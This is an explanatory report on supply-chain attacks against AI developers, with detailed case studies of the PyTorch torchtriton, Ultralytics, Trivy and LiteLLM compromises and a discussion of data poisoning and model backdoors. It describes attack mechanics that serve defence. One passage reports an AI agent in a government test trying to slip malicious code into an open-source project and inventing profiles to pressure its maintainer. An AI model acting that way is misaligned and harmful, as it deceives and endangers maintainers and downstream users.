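# Supply-chain and developer-targeted attacks on AI systems: protecting training pipelines, dependencies and staff

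## What an AI developer depends on and what attackers want

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim already trusts, such as a software library, a dataset or a supplier's account. The attacker tampers with it once and waits for the victim to use it. Such attacks are older than machine learning, but AI developers are more exposed to them than most companies. Besides the free software that every technology company uses, they take in text from across the web, human judgements bought from agencies, and often a model that someone else trained.

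In a developer-targeted attack, the attacker tricks or steals from someone who has access, such as an engineer or the volunteer who maintains a popular library. An insider already has access and doesn't need to do either. Developer-targeted and supply-chain attacks often occur together, since stealing one programmer's password is a good way to get malware into a library that thousands of companies install.

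In programming, a dependency is anything made by others that a project needs to build or run. In AI, the word covers data and models as well as software.

### One model, from raw data to release

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) outlines the training data for Claude Opus 5, a language model that the company put on the European market on 23 July 2026. According to the summary, the training text came to more than ten trillion tokens, or word fragments. Some of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from datasets on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic's own crawler gathered more pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Anyone who can edit a public web page can therefore put text where the crawler may collect it, though Anthropic filters what it collects.

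Anthropic licensed some datasets from rightsholders and obtained others under contract from third parties it does not name. It also used chats from users who allow it, the contents of physical texts, and synthetic data, meaning text and images generated by other models. Changes at any of these sources can go unnoticed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats data vendors' cleaning procedures and the routing rules in collection software as dependencies in their own right. A vendor can change its cleaning procedure without a version number to mark the change, and a new routing rule can alter the mix of a dataset while the training code stays the same.

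Pretraining, the first long stage of training, turns this text into a model that predicts text. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant, with the help of human workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes workers recruited through outside platforms who choose between answers, judge safety and try to make the model misbehave. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors vetted them.

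Anthropic's summary covers only data, so the software described here is what AI developers typically use. A framework such as PyTorch performs the calculations for training, and communication libraries from the chipmaker NVIDIA coordinate the many processors involved. Training runs on a cluster of machines, often rented from a cloud company, and each machine usually starts from a container image, a ready-made bundle of system files and libraries. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, when NVIDIA patches one of its shared images, the environment changes for every training job and every public service built on it.

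Anthropic lists no other model as a dependency of Opus 5, although other models generated some of its training data. Most smaller developers cannot afford pretraining, so they start from a finished model. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes a GitHub project, ML-Mamba, that relies on two Hugging Face models, which their makers had trained further on two Hugging Face datasets. Anyone who tampered with either dataset before that training could have affected ML-Mamba without changing its code.

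The last outside layer is the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), an automated system that tests, builds and publishes software whenever someone changes the code. It holds credentials for the places where a company publishes packages and models, and often for its live servers too. The people who can change the code matter just as much, and so do coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands with a programmer's access. Whatever these agents install ends up on the company's systems. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its products.

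### How one bad package reaches a training job

A package is a bundle of code with a name and version number that other programmers can install with a single command. The command fetches the package from a registry, a public download service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package's maintainer is the person with the right to change and release it. To release a new version, a maintainer or a build pipeline commonly presents a publishing token, which is a long secret string. The registry accepts the release from anyone who presents the token, including a thief.

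Users can check a download using its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A developer can record the hash of a version they have tested and make installation fail if the file later differs. Fixing a dependency to an exact version or hash is called pinning. Pinning keeps the dependency the same, but does little to help if the first copy was already compromised.

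A publisher computes a signature from a file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key approved exactly that file. But someone who steals the key can also sign files. An intruder inside the build pipeline can get a malicious file signed too, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress that its signature is valid because the legitimate system produced the file. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from, have a similar problem.

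PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training runs, gives a real case to build a small example on. On 30 April 2026 someone published two versions of it, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, that contained a credential stealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens from the machine it runs on. Suppose a laboratory's training job looked like this, with invented names for the two packages that the laboratory picked itself:

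```
training job
├── finetune-kit                   picked by the laboratory
│   └── pytorch-lightning 2.6.3    contains the credential stealer
│       ├── torch
│       └── torchmetrics
└── dataset-reader                 picked by the laboratory
```

Lightning is a transitive dependency, a dependency of a dependency, and the laboratory's engineers may never have thought about it. If finetune-kit required "version 2.6 or newer", a fresh installation that day could fetch the bad release automatically. When a program loads a package, Python runs the package's code with all the program's rights. The stealer can therefore read the keys that a training job normally needs to reach its datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers it has learned).

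Pinning version 2.6.1 would have protected the laboratory. Lightning's maintainers later advised users to do this, replace every exposed credential and rebuild affected machines. Their advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republished as *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), had still not identified the cause on 12 May. The security company Sonatype blames a hijacked publisher account. Its *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* adds that the malware also published infected package versions, so a victim who maintained a package could spread the infection to others.

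Real dependency trees are far larger than this one. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, covering every job from collecting data to serving users. The projects declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the count to 11,508. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the other packages another 309 million, so a developer who chose this stack would also take on nearly four times as much code that they hadn't selected.

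Shared infrastructure, such as container software, build systems and monitoring, accounts for 51 million of the stack's 82.6 million lines of code and for most of its transitive dependencies. One bad component there can reach data collection, training and the public service at once. The totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude figures. No single training job loads the whole stack, and half of it serves other purposes, but the count omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components and anything that loads only at run time, such as graphics drivers.

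### Four things an attacker may want

Most recorded attacks target credentials or secrets. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the criminal group TeamPCP had compromised several popular open-source projects that March and stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build environments. TeamPCP then made money from them through partners in ransomware and extortion. One of the projects was LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many companies' AI services and so tends to be installed where the keys for those services are stored.

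Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was among the victims. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the breach, which may have exposed secrets including methods for training leading models. A laboratory can therefore lose research through a supplier's dependency even if no one breaks into its own network.

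A second aim is to alter the model, so that training succeeds but the result is wrong in a way the attacker has chosen. Poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. An attacker could also replace the finished weights with altered ones. Researchers have shown that such attacks can be cheap (one team estimated that poisoning a web-scale dataset would cost $60), but there is no evidence of a real attack of this kind on a leading laboratory. Google's analysts found that attackers in early 2026 targeted the software around frontier models, while the models themselves resisted direct compromise well. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a good backdoor is hard to notice.

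An attacker may instead want to disrupt training by crashing runs, corrupting checkpoints or quietly making the model learn badly. This wastes expensive machine time and can delay a competitor. It requires access to the cluster more than ingenuity, which may be why the best-known case, at ByteDance, involved an insider. Crude sabotage shows up quickly, but small errors scattered through a run are harder to recognize as sabotage because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons.

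The fourth aim is to reach the developer's users. Whoever controls a company's build pipeline or publishing token can send malware to its customers under its name. Attackers struck LiteLLM again in October 2026, and users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could reach.

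Achieving one of these aims helps attackers achieve the others. A stolen token that one criminal uses for extortion today would let a different attacker change a dataset or stop a training run, so describing the incidents so far as "only theft" understates how serious they are.

### Who the attackers are

Criminals account for much of the theft and for the malware sent on to users. Attacks through open-source packages suit them because they need less planning and fewer resources than tampering with a vendor's software updates, according to guidance from Google and its security firm Mandiant, covered in *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks* (Mitchell, 2026).

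States also use the same route. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a surge of poisoned open-source packages to a North Korean group. A state would have better reasons than a criminal to secretly alter a rival's model, but this is an inference from motive.

Insiders are employees, contractors or partners who misuse their legitimate access. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic established that some workers at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to its models through a flaw, The Next Web reports. They used the models, including one of the company's most capable, outside their assigned work, but took no weights or customer data. Other insiders could do more harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists copying data out,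 making unsafe policy changes, abusing logs and preventing a return to an earlier version. It recommends approval workflows, audit logs and splitting duties between people as defences against insiders, and signed files and dependency scans against outsiders who tamper with packages or models.

Researchers carry out attacks to show that they work, then publish the results. Much of what is known about altering models comes from this research, including an early demonstration that a maliciously trained model can pass standard tests and still respond to its attacker's trigger. One recent case fits none of these groups. During a British government test in 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

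### Why a tampered model is harder to find and repair

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the files in an AI system into symbolic and trained files. Symbolic files, such as training scripts and configuration files, contain logic that a person wrote and that others can read or compare line by line between versions. Model weights are trained files. They consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do.

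Ordinary software also allows a second check. If a build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it from the same source gets an identical file, so a different hash means that something has interfered. Training can't be checked this way because computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of processor cores finish their work in a slightly different order each time, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. A checkpoint's hash can show that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but not how the training went.

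Nobody reads 392 million lines of source code, and malicious packages do get through. But once somebody suspects a package, an analyst can find the malicious lines and work out what they do, often within hours. Investigating a suspect model is much slower. Testers can try a great many inputs without finding a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

A poisoned model can also be harder to repair than a compromised package. Lightning's users could go back to version 2.6.1 and change their passwords. A developer with a poisoned model may have to find a checkpoint from before the poisoning, if one exists, and train again from there. If the bad data went in at the start, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the most resource-intensive step, which only a few organisations can carry out.

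By then other people may have built on the model. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The images had come from the web along with the rest of the dataset, and no attack was involved. The researchers recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software recorded which models derived from it, and nobody could produce a full list.

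## Two early attacks on machine learning packages: PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a fake package under a name that PyTorch was already using, and people who installed a test version of PyTorch got the fake. Two years later an attacker tampered with the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a library for detecting objects in images, and the project published malware under its own name. In both cases an ordinary install command fetched a malicious package, so victims would have noticed little difference, but a check that catches a fake package can miss a corrupted build.

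### PyTorch and the unclaimed name

Besides its stable versions, PyTorch offers a nightly build, an automatic daily release for people who want the newest features. In late 2022, the Linux nightly depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index (a download site) rather than on PyPI. When people installed the nightly, pip, Python's standard installer, searched both indexes.

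Nobody had registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so anyone could. This was dangerous because pip gathers files from every index the user has listed and picks the best match, whichever index it came from, as *PEP 708*, a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, explains (Stufft, 2023). According to NVD's *CVE-2018-20225*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, pip takes the highest version number even if the user wanted the private package. Security researchers call the resulting attack dependency confusion. If a company keeps a private package at version 2.1, an outsider who learns the name can upload a package with the same name to PyPI as version 99 and wait for the company's machines to install it.

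The trick was well known by then. The researcher Alex Birsan had used it to get into 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

PyTorch learned of the fake torchtriton at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December 2022. Its notice told everyone who had installed the Linux nightly through pip since 25 December to uninstall it at once. Users of the stable version were safe. The fake package contained a program that collected:

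- the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep keys;
- the system's list of user accounts;
- the settings for Git, the tool that tracks changes to code;
- SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other machines;
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, skipping any of about 100 kilobytes or more.

It sent all this out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers normally make to find the address of a website.

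PyTorch's notice gives no download count, but Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386 downloads. Fewer people may well have lost data, because the malicious program ran only when someone's code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default.

The uploader claimed to be a researcher. According to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a message on the fake package's PyPI page described it as a way to find dependency confusion vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* gives reasons to doubt the claim: the program took SSH keys off victims' machines, though an ethical hacker would leave such keys alone, and it was obfuscated and tried to avoid running on the virtual machines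 that analysts use.

PyTorch withdrew the affected nightly builds and renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton. This time it registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take the name.

### Dependency confusion is still possible in pip

The dummy package protects only one package name, and the pip behaviour that made the attack possible remains. NVD lists every version of pip as affected but marks the entry as disputed, on the grounds that pip works as intended and users are responsible for adding extra indexes safely.

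Stufft's proposal was the main attempt at a general fix. An index would declare which of its packages were the same project as a package on another index, and if pip found one name on two indexes without such a declaration, it would stop with an error. Paul Moore, who had the final say, accepted the proposal provisionally, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. After three years only PyPI had done so. Moore's *Proposal* (2026), the forum thread in which he suggested giving up, includes a PyPI administrator's count of how projects had used the new field. Of 880 entries, 813 pointed to a project's source code, which was not the field's purpose. Only 13 pointed to another index, and some of those links were broken. Neither indexes nor installers had much reason to adopt the scheme before the other did. Moore rejected the proposal in spring 2026.

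A simpler remedy is to search the indexes in order and stop at the first one that has the package. Astral's newer installer, uv, does this by default, and its documentation cites torchtriton as an example of what this prevents. In the same thread, Moore said index priority was planned for pip, but the highlights in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 don't include it.

So anyone who uses pip with an extra index still has to take precautions. Pinning to a hash works, as Stufft notes, because pip discards files with the wrong hash before it chooses among the rest. But it works poorly for nightly builds, which people install to get the newest version.

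### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

Ultralytics makes the YOLO family of object-detection models. Its library had almost 60 million downloads by the time of the attack, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. The project used GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service, which runs scripts called workflows in response to events such as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and anyone with a free account can usually open one on a public project.

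A stranger's pull request shouldn't have access to a project's secrets, and GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger withholds them. But another trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs a workflow with the project's own credentials, which some tasks need, such as a check that must log in to a private service. Ultralytics used this trigger for a workflow that formatted contributed code.

One step of that workflow inserted the name of the contributor's branch (a named line of changes) directly into a command. Snyk traces the break-in to two pull requests from an account called openimbot, both with branch names written as commands. GitHub's server ran those commands, and because they were in the branch names, no maintainer had to approve or read the proposed changes first.

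The injected command stole a token for the build cache and did not change the source code. The cache holds downloaded libraries and other files from earlier runs so that the pipeline doesn't have to fetch or build them again. Seven months earlier, *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described how to abuse this cache. All the workflows on a project's main branch shared it, so a minor workflow could store files there that the release workflow would later use. GitHub didn't check that the files in a cache entry matched its label, and the release workflow would unpack them over its own files.

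Khan had tried this on Angular, Google's web framework, with Google's permission. The planted file took effect but broke Angular's builds because it was a few days out of date. Khan had separately reported to GitHub that a stolen cache token stayed valid for six hours, even after the workflow had finished. GitHub replied that this was not a significant security risk. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, recovered the deleted script from the Ultralytics attack and found that it was a copy of the one Khan had published.

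Ultralytics' normal release workflow then took the clean source, restored the poisoned cache, and built and published version 8.3.41 at 20:51 UTC on 4 December 2024. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, gives the times from PyPI's logs. Version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for more than twelve hours. The next release, 8.3.42, contained the same malware and was available for one hour.

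The malware downloaded XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's processor. It started when a user created a YOLO model, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024). Miners are easy to notice. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* describes how one user reported a processor running at 100 per cent after the update, and others found that Google's Colab service had blocked machines running YOLO. Somebody also compared the package with the code on GitHub and found differences. William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits who investigated the attack, called Ultralytics "very lucky". A credential stealer would have been much harder to notice.

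About 36 hours later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time directly with a publishing token rather than through the pipeline. Ultralytics had already moved to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named workflow that holds only short-lived credentials. But Ultralytics had not revoked an older token, which its workflows could still read.

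### What the attestations revealed

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 carried valid provenance attestations. Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff, whose company had helped build the attestation system, replied that the attack had not. The attestations correctly linked the files to Ultralytics' own workflow and a particular state of the source code, but they could not show that the workflow had used a poisoned cache.

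The attestations still helped the investigators. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they immediately showed that the project's GitHub workflow had published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which ruled out a stolen token. The malicious code had to have come from either the source or the build, and later investigation traced it to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository, which showed that someone had used a token to publish them.

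PyPI expects attacks like the one on Ultralytics to become less effective once installers check that packages have the expected provenance. In December 2024, an ordinary user could infer little from a missing attestation, because only about 9 per cent of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release.

### A fake package and a corrupted build

The malicious torchtriton was a different package from PyTorch's own and came from a different publisher, so any check on where the file came from would have exposed it. Ultralytics 8.3.41 would have passed every check of that kind, because it had the right name and publisher and a valid attestation pointing to clean source code. A user could have caught the malware only by examining the finished package, comparing it with an independent build from the same source, or watching what it did when it ran.

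Pinning would have protected existing users in both cases, but not anyone who first installed Ultralytics on the night of 4 December.

### GitHub closed the cache route in 2026

GitHub took about a year and a half to block the route from an outsider's pull request to the release cache. By January 2025 it had stopped workflows from writing to the cache after they finished, but Khan noted that the core technique still worked. In December 2025 GitHub made the risky trigger always use the workflow file from a project's default branch, as described in its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). This stops attackers from exploiting an outdated copy on another branch, but doesn't prevent them from exploiting a flaw in the current one. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports that attackers successfully used the cache route again in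 May 2026, against the web-development project TanStack.

GitHub made two further changes in June 2026. Its standard tool for fetching code now refuses by default to fetch an outsider's proposed changes into a workflow that holds the project's secrets (GitHub, 2026). This would not have stopped the Ultralytics attack, which got in through a branch name and didn't depend on fetching code that way. The second change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), would have stopped it. Workflows that outsiders can trigger now get a token that can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. The command hidden in openimbot's branch name would still have run, but the attacker could not have used the stolen cache token to plant files.

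GitHub's own description of the change is the evidence that this route is closed, and it is specific enough to be convincing. The change covers only workflows that outsiders can trigger. A workflow that runs when a maintainer changes the code can still write to the cache, and Khan warned in 2024 that a compromised dependency in such a workflow could poison the cache too. He advised building releases without a cache, which takes longer but removes the problem.

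Careless workflows remain common. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a penetration-testing company scanned about 30,000 important repositories and found more than 300 that an attacker could fully exploit.

After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI opened a tracking issue about unused tokens in projects that publish by other means, since these tokens are probably safe to revoke. But projects still have to revoke their old credentials, and in 2026 attackers used an unrevoked key to target LiteLLM's users.

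## LiteLLM, compromised in March and again in October 2026

The unrevoked key led to the second attack on LiteLLM in seven months. In March 2026, criminals stole the project's publishing token and uploaded a credential stealer directly to PyPI. LiteLLM then redesigned its build pipeline so that a stolen token would no longer be enough to publish a release. In October, an attacker took control of the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish another credential stealer.

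### Why a gateway is worth attacking

Companies that sell access to language models expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM, from the startup BerriAI, translates between them, so a programmer can write requests in one format and send them to any of more than 100 models. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), from the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM was present in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in its data.

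Some programmers use LiteLLM as a library inside their own code. Companies also run it as a gateway (or proxy), a server to which all their staff and applications send their requests. The gateway attaches the right key, forwards each request and tracks spending. It keeps the company's keys for every provider together in a database. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that a break-in at that one server therefore exposes all the accounts behind it. Martin reports that criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims with the bill, a practice Wiz calls LLMjacking.

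LiteLLM also ends up on machines whose owners never chose it, because it is installed along with any package that depends on it. *LiteLLM Hack*, by the AI company FutureSearch, lists 2,337 such packages on PyPI. People and pipelines install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, so a malicious version could steal publishing credentials from projects that had added it as a security precaution.

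On 19 March 2026 TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, through aqua-bot, an account that Aqua used for automated jobs. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group pushed it to GitHub and to the registries for Docker, a system for packaging software in containers. The group also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. A tag is a readable label for one state of the code, and anyone with write access can move it to another, so projects that asked for an older trivy-action by its tag could still get the malicious code. Pinning to a hash of the exact code would have protected them, which is why PyPI recommends hashes over tags.

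LiteLLM ran Trivy in its security checks. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), blames a combination of three weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment on CircleCI, a build service. The credentials for releasing packages were stored in that environment as permanent secrets, so the scanner could read the publishing token even though it did not need it. LiteLLM also had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline could pick up the altered scanner without anyone deciding to upgrade.

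Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their current understanding, and it is well supported. PyPI also traces the exposed token to Trivy, and Boost Security Labs reports that researcher Rami McCarthy linked LiteLLM's CircleCI pipeline to the Trivy attack within hours.

TeamPCP used each set of stolen credentials to reach the next target. On 23 March it apparently used some to push malicious updates to KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, according to Akamai (2026). On 24 March it uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. On 27 March it compromised Telnyx, a library for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs stresses that LiteLLM and Telnyx were the real projects, not packages with misspelt names. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that attackers create for the purpose.

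Neither malicious LiteLLM version had a matching release on GitHub, because the attackers had bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch. A user who compared the package with the public source would have noticed the difference, as with the last two malicious Ultralytics versions, but an ordinary install command doesn't check for this.

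### Malware that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers started their credential stealer in two ways. In version 1.82.7, they put it in the gateway code, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM and did not affect developers who used LiteLLM purely as a library. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and also started the stealer from a file called `litellm_init.pth`, as HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains.

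Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Each time Python starts, before running the user's program, it reads every file in that folder whose name ends in `.pth`. These files mainly list other folders where Python should look for code. But Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, and some legitimate tools depend on this to set themselves up early.

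Any Python program in the same environment would start the stealer, whether it was a training script, a test or a data-cleaning tool, so the victim did not have to use LiteLLM or even know about it. PyPI and FutureSearch both report that the malware ran during installation.

The stealer searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and access tokens for Kubernetes, software that manages clusters of machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch adds that the stealer looked for cryptocurrency wallets and tried to spread to other machines in a Kubernetes cluster.

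A programming mistake exposed the attack. The code in the `.pth` file started a second copy of Python to do its work in the background. That copy also read the `.pth` file at startup and launched another, which did the same. Processes multiplied until the machine ran out of memory, a failure called a fork bomb.

At 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, the code editor Cursor launched an old FutureSearch tool on the laptop of McMahon, an engineer at the company. The tool depended on LiteLLM and fetched the newest version. The laptop froze, and McMahon traced the problem to the `.pth` file, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a session that ended with a public warning and that FutureSearch (2026) published. McMahon argues that AI tools now let developers without security training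 raise an alarm much faster, although they also speed up the writing of malware.

The attackers also tried to bury LiteLLM users' reports of the problem by flooding the GitHub discussion with bot accounts. FutureSearch cites an analysis by McCarthy that found a 76 per cent overlap between these accounts and those that had earlier disrupted discussion of Trivy.

Even a competent version of the malware might have been noticed. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's automated tools blocked both compromised versions of the package within seconds of publication. Those tools protect Sonatype's customers, but everyone else had to wait for PyPI to act.

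### How long the March packages were available

Published accounts of how long the compromised packages were available differ by a factor of almost four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, with PyPI quarantining the packages at 11:25. Sonatype says at least two hours, and PyPI itself says 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would mean they were available until about 13:11.

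PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Its timeline also conflicts with the shorter estimates. PyPI received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, when by FutureSearch's estimate the packages would already have been in quarantine for half an hour. LiteLLM sensibly warns everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, though that window is much longer than its own estimate of 40 minutes.

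The download counts also differ. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public logs for its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. The per-minute rates are closer, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's pipeline may download the same package many times in a morning, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway.

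PyPI compared the rate with LiteLLM's normal traffic, about 1,700 installs a minute, and concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installs simply took the latest version. FutureSearch looked at the other side of the problem, the version rules in packages that depend on LiteLLM:

| Rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Could fetch the malware? |
|---|---:|---|
| No restriction | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
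| Maximum version, but high enough to include 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum version below these | 74 | No |
| Exact safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 88 per cent of the packages allowed the malicious versions. Libraries ordinarily allow a range of versions because two libraries that required different exact versions of the same dependency could not run together. A company that builds a finished application can fix its own versions with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of everything it installs. But as FutureSearch points out, the lock file does not protect other people who install the company's library. They get whatever dependency versions the library's published rules allow.

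The March compromise did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image for the gateway, because the image pinned its dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI.

### Mercor and the stolen credentials

Removing the two packages from PyPI could not cancel the keys the malware had already sent to the attackers. Each key worked until its owner replaced it. By the time of Akamai's report, the ransomware group Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, so a company whose credentials had leaked could expect other criminals to try them.

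The total damage is uncertain. The security company Hudson Rock found a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Of these, 118,829 contained data from machines that run build pipelines, with links to 2,488 business domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The estimate for organisations fits the archive, but the one for pipelines looks too high, since it almost equals the total number of files and only 27 per cent of those contained data from pipeline machines.

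Mercor was the known victim that mattered most to AI laboratories. The company confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, but the four-terabyte figure comes only from Lapsus$, an extortion gang with an obvious reason to exaggerate. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got involved, though Google found that TeamPCP worked with extortion partners, which is one possible explanation.

Meta, which paused its work with Mercor, had a problem even if the four-terabyte figure was exaggerated. A supplier's files can contain the tasks a laboratory pays people to do, its instructions for grading answers and examples of the answers it prefers. A competitor could learn from these which abilities the laboratory is working on and how it teaches them.

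**There is no public evidence that anyone altered training data at Mercor.** The known harm is theft. To alter the data, the attackers would have needed credentials that allowed them to change files, and a way to do so before the customer collected the data. Stolen credentials sometimes do allow changes, and a laboratory that checks a delivery for quality might miss a few planted examples among thousands of good ones. But TeamPCP's recorded behaviour was to collect credentials quickly and make money from them, and changing a model's training data would be a slow and uncertain way to make money.

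The question would be easier to settle if the supplier computed a hash of each batch when its workers finished and stored the hashes somewhere that could not be accessed with the file server's credentials. The laboratory could then detect later changes. This would not help against a dishonest worker who wrote bad examples from the start.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, Martin reports. The group had released a worm in May that spread through other projects' packages.

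### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM paused releases, replaced the affected credentials and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. LiteLLM also deleted about 6,000 open branches from its repositories. A second firm, Veria Labs, checked the previous 20 versions, and neither it nor LiteLLM found signs of tampering.

The company then redesigned the pipeline to address the weaknesses Dholakia and Jaff identified. Tests, security scans and publishing would run in separate environments, so a compromised scanner could no longer read release credentials. LiteLLM pinned its GitHub Actions steps and began pinning the tools on CircleCI. It planned to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages, and added zizmor, a tool that looks for unsafe workflows. It also adopted Trusted Publishing and began to sign its Docker images.

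The first release from the new pipeline, version 1.83.0, came out on 30 March. According to PyTorchKR, LiteLLM also moved its release process into a separate repository, so permission to edit the code no longer included permission to publish a release.

These measures were a good response to the March attack. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented it, because the attackers would have needed to compromise the GitHub workflow as well as steal a PyPI token, but in October an attacker compromised the workflow.

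### The key that nobody revoked

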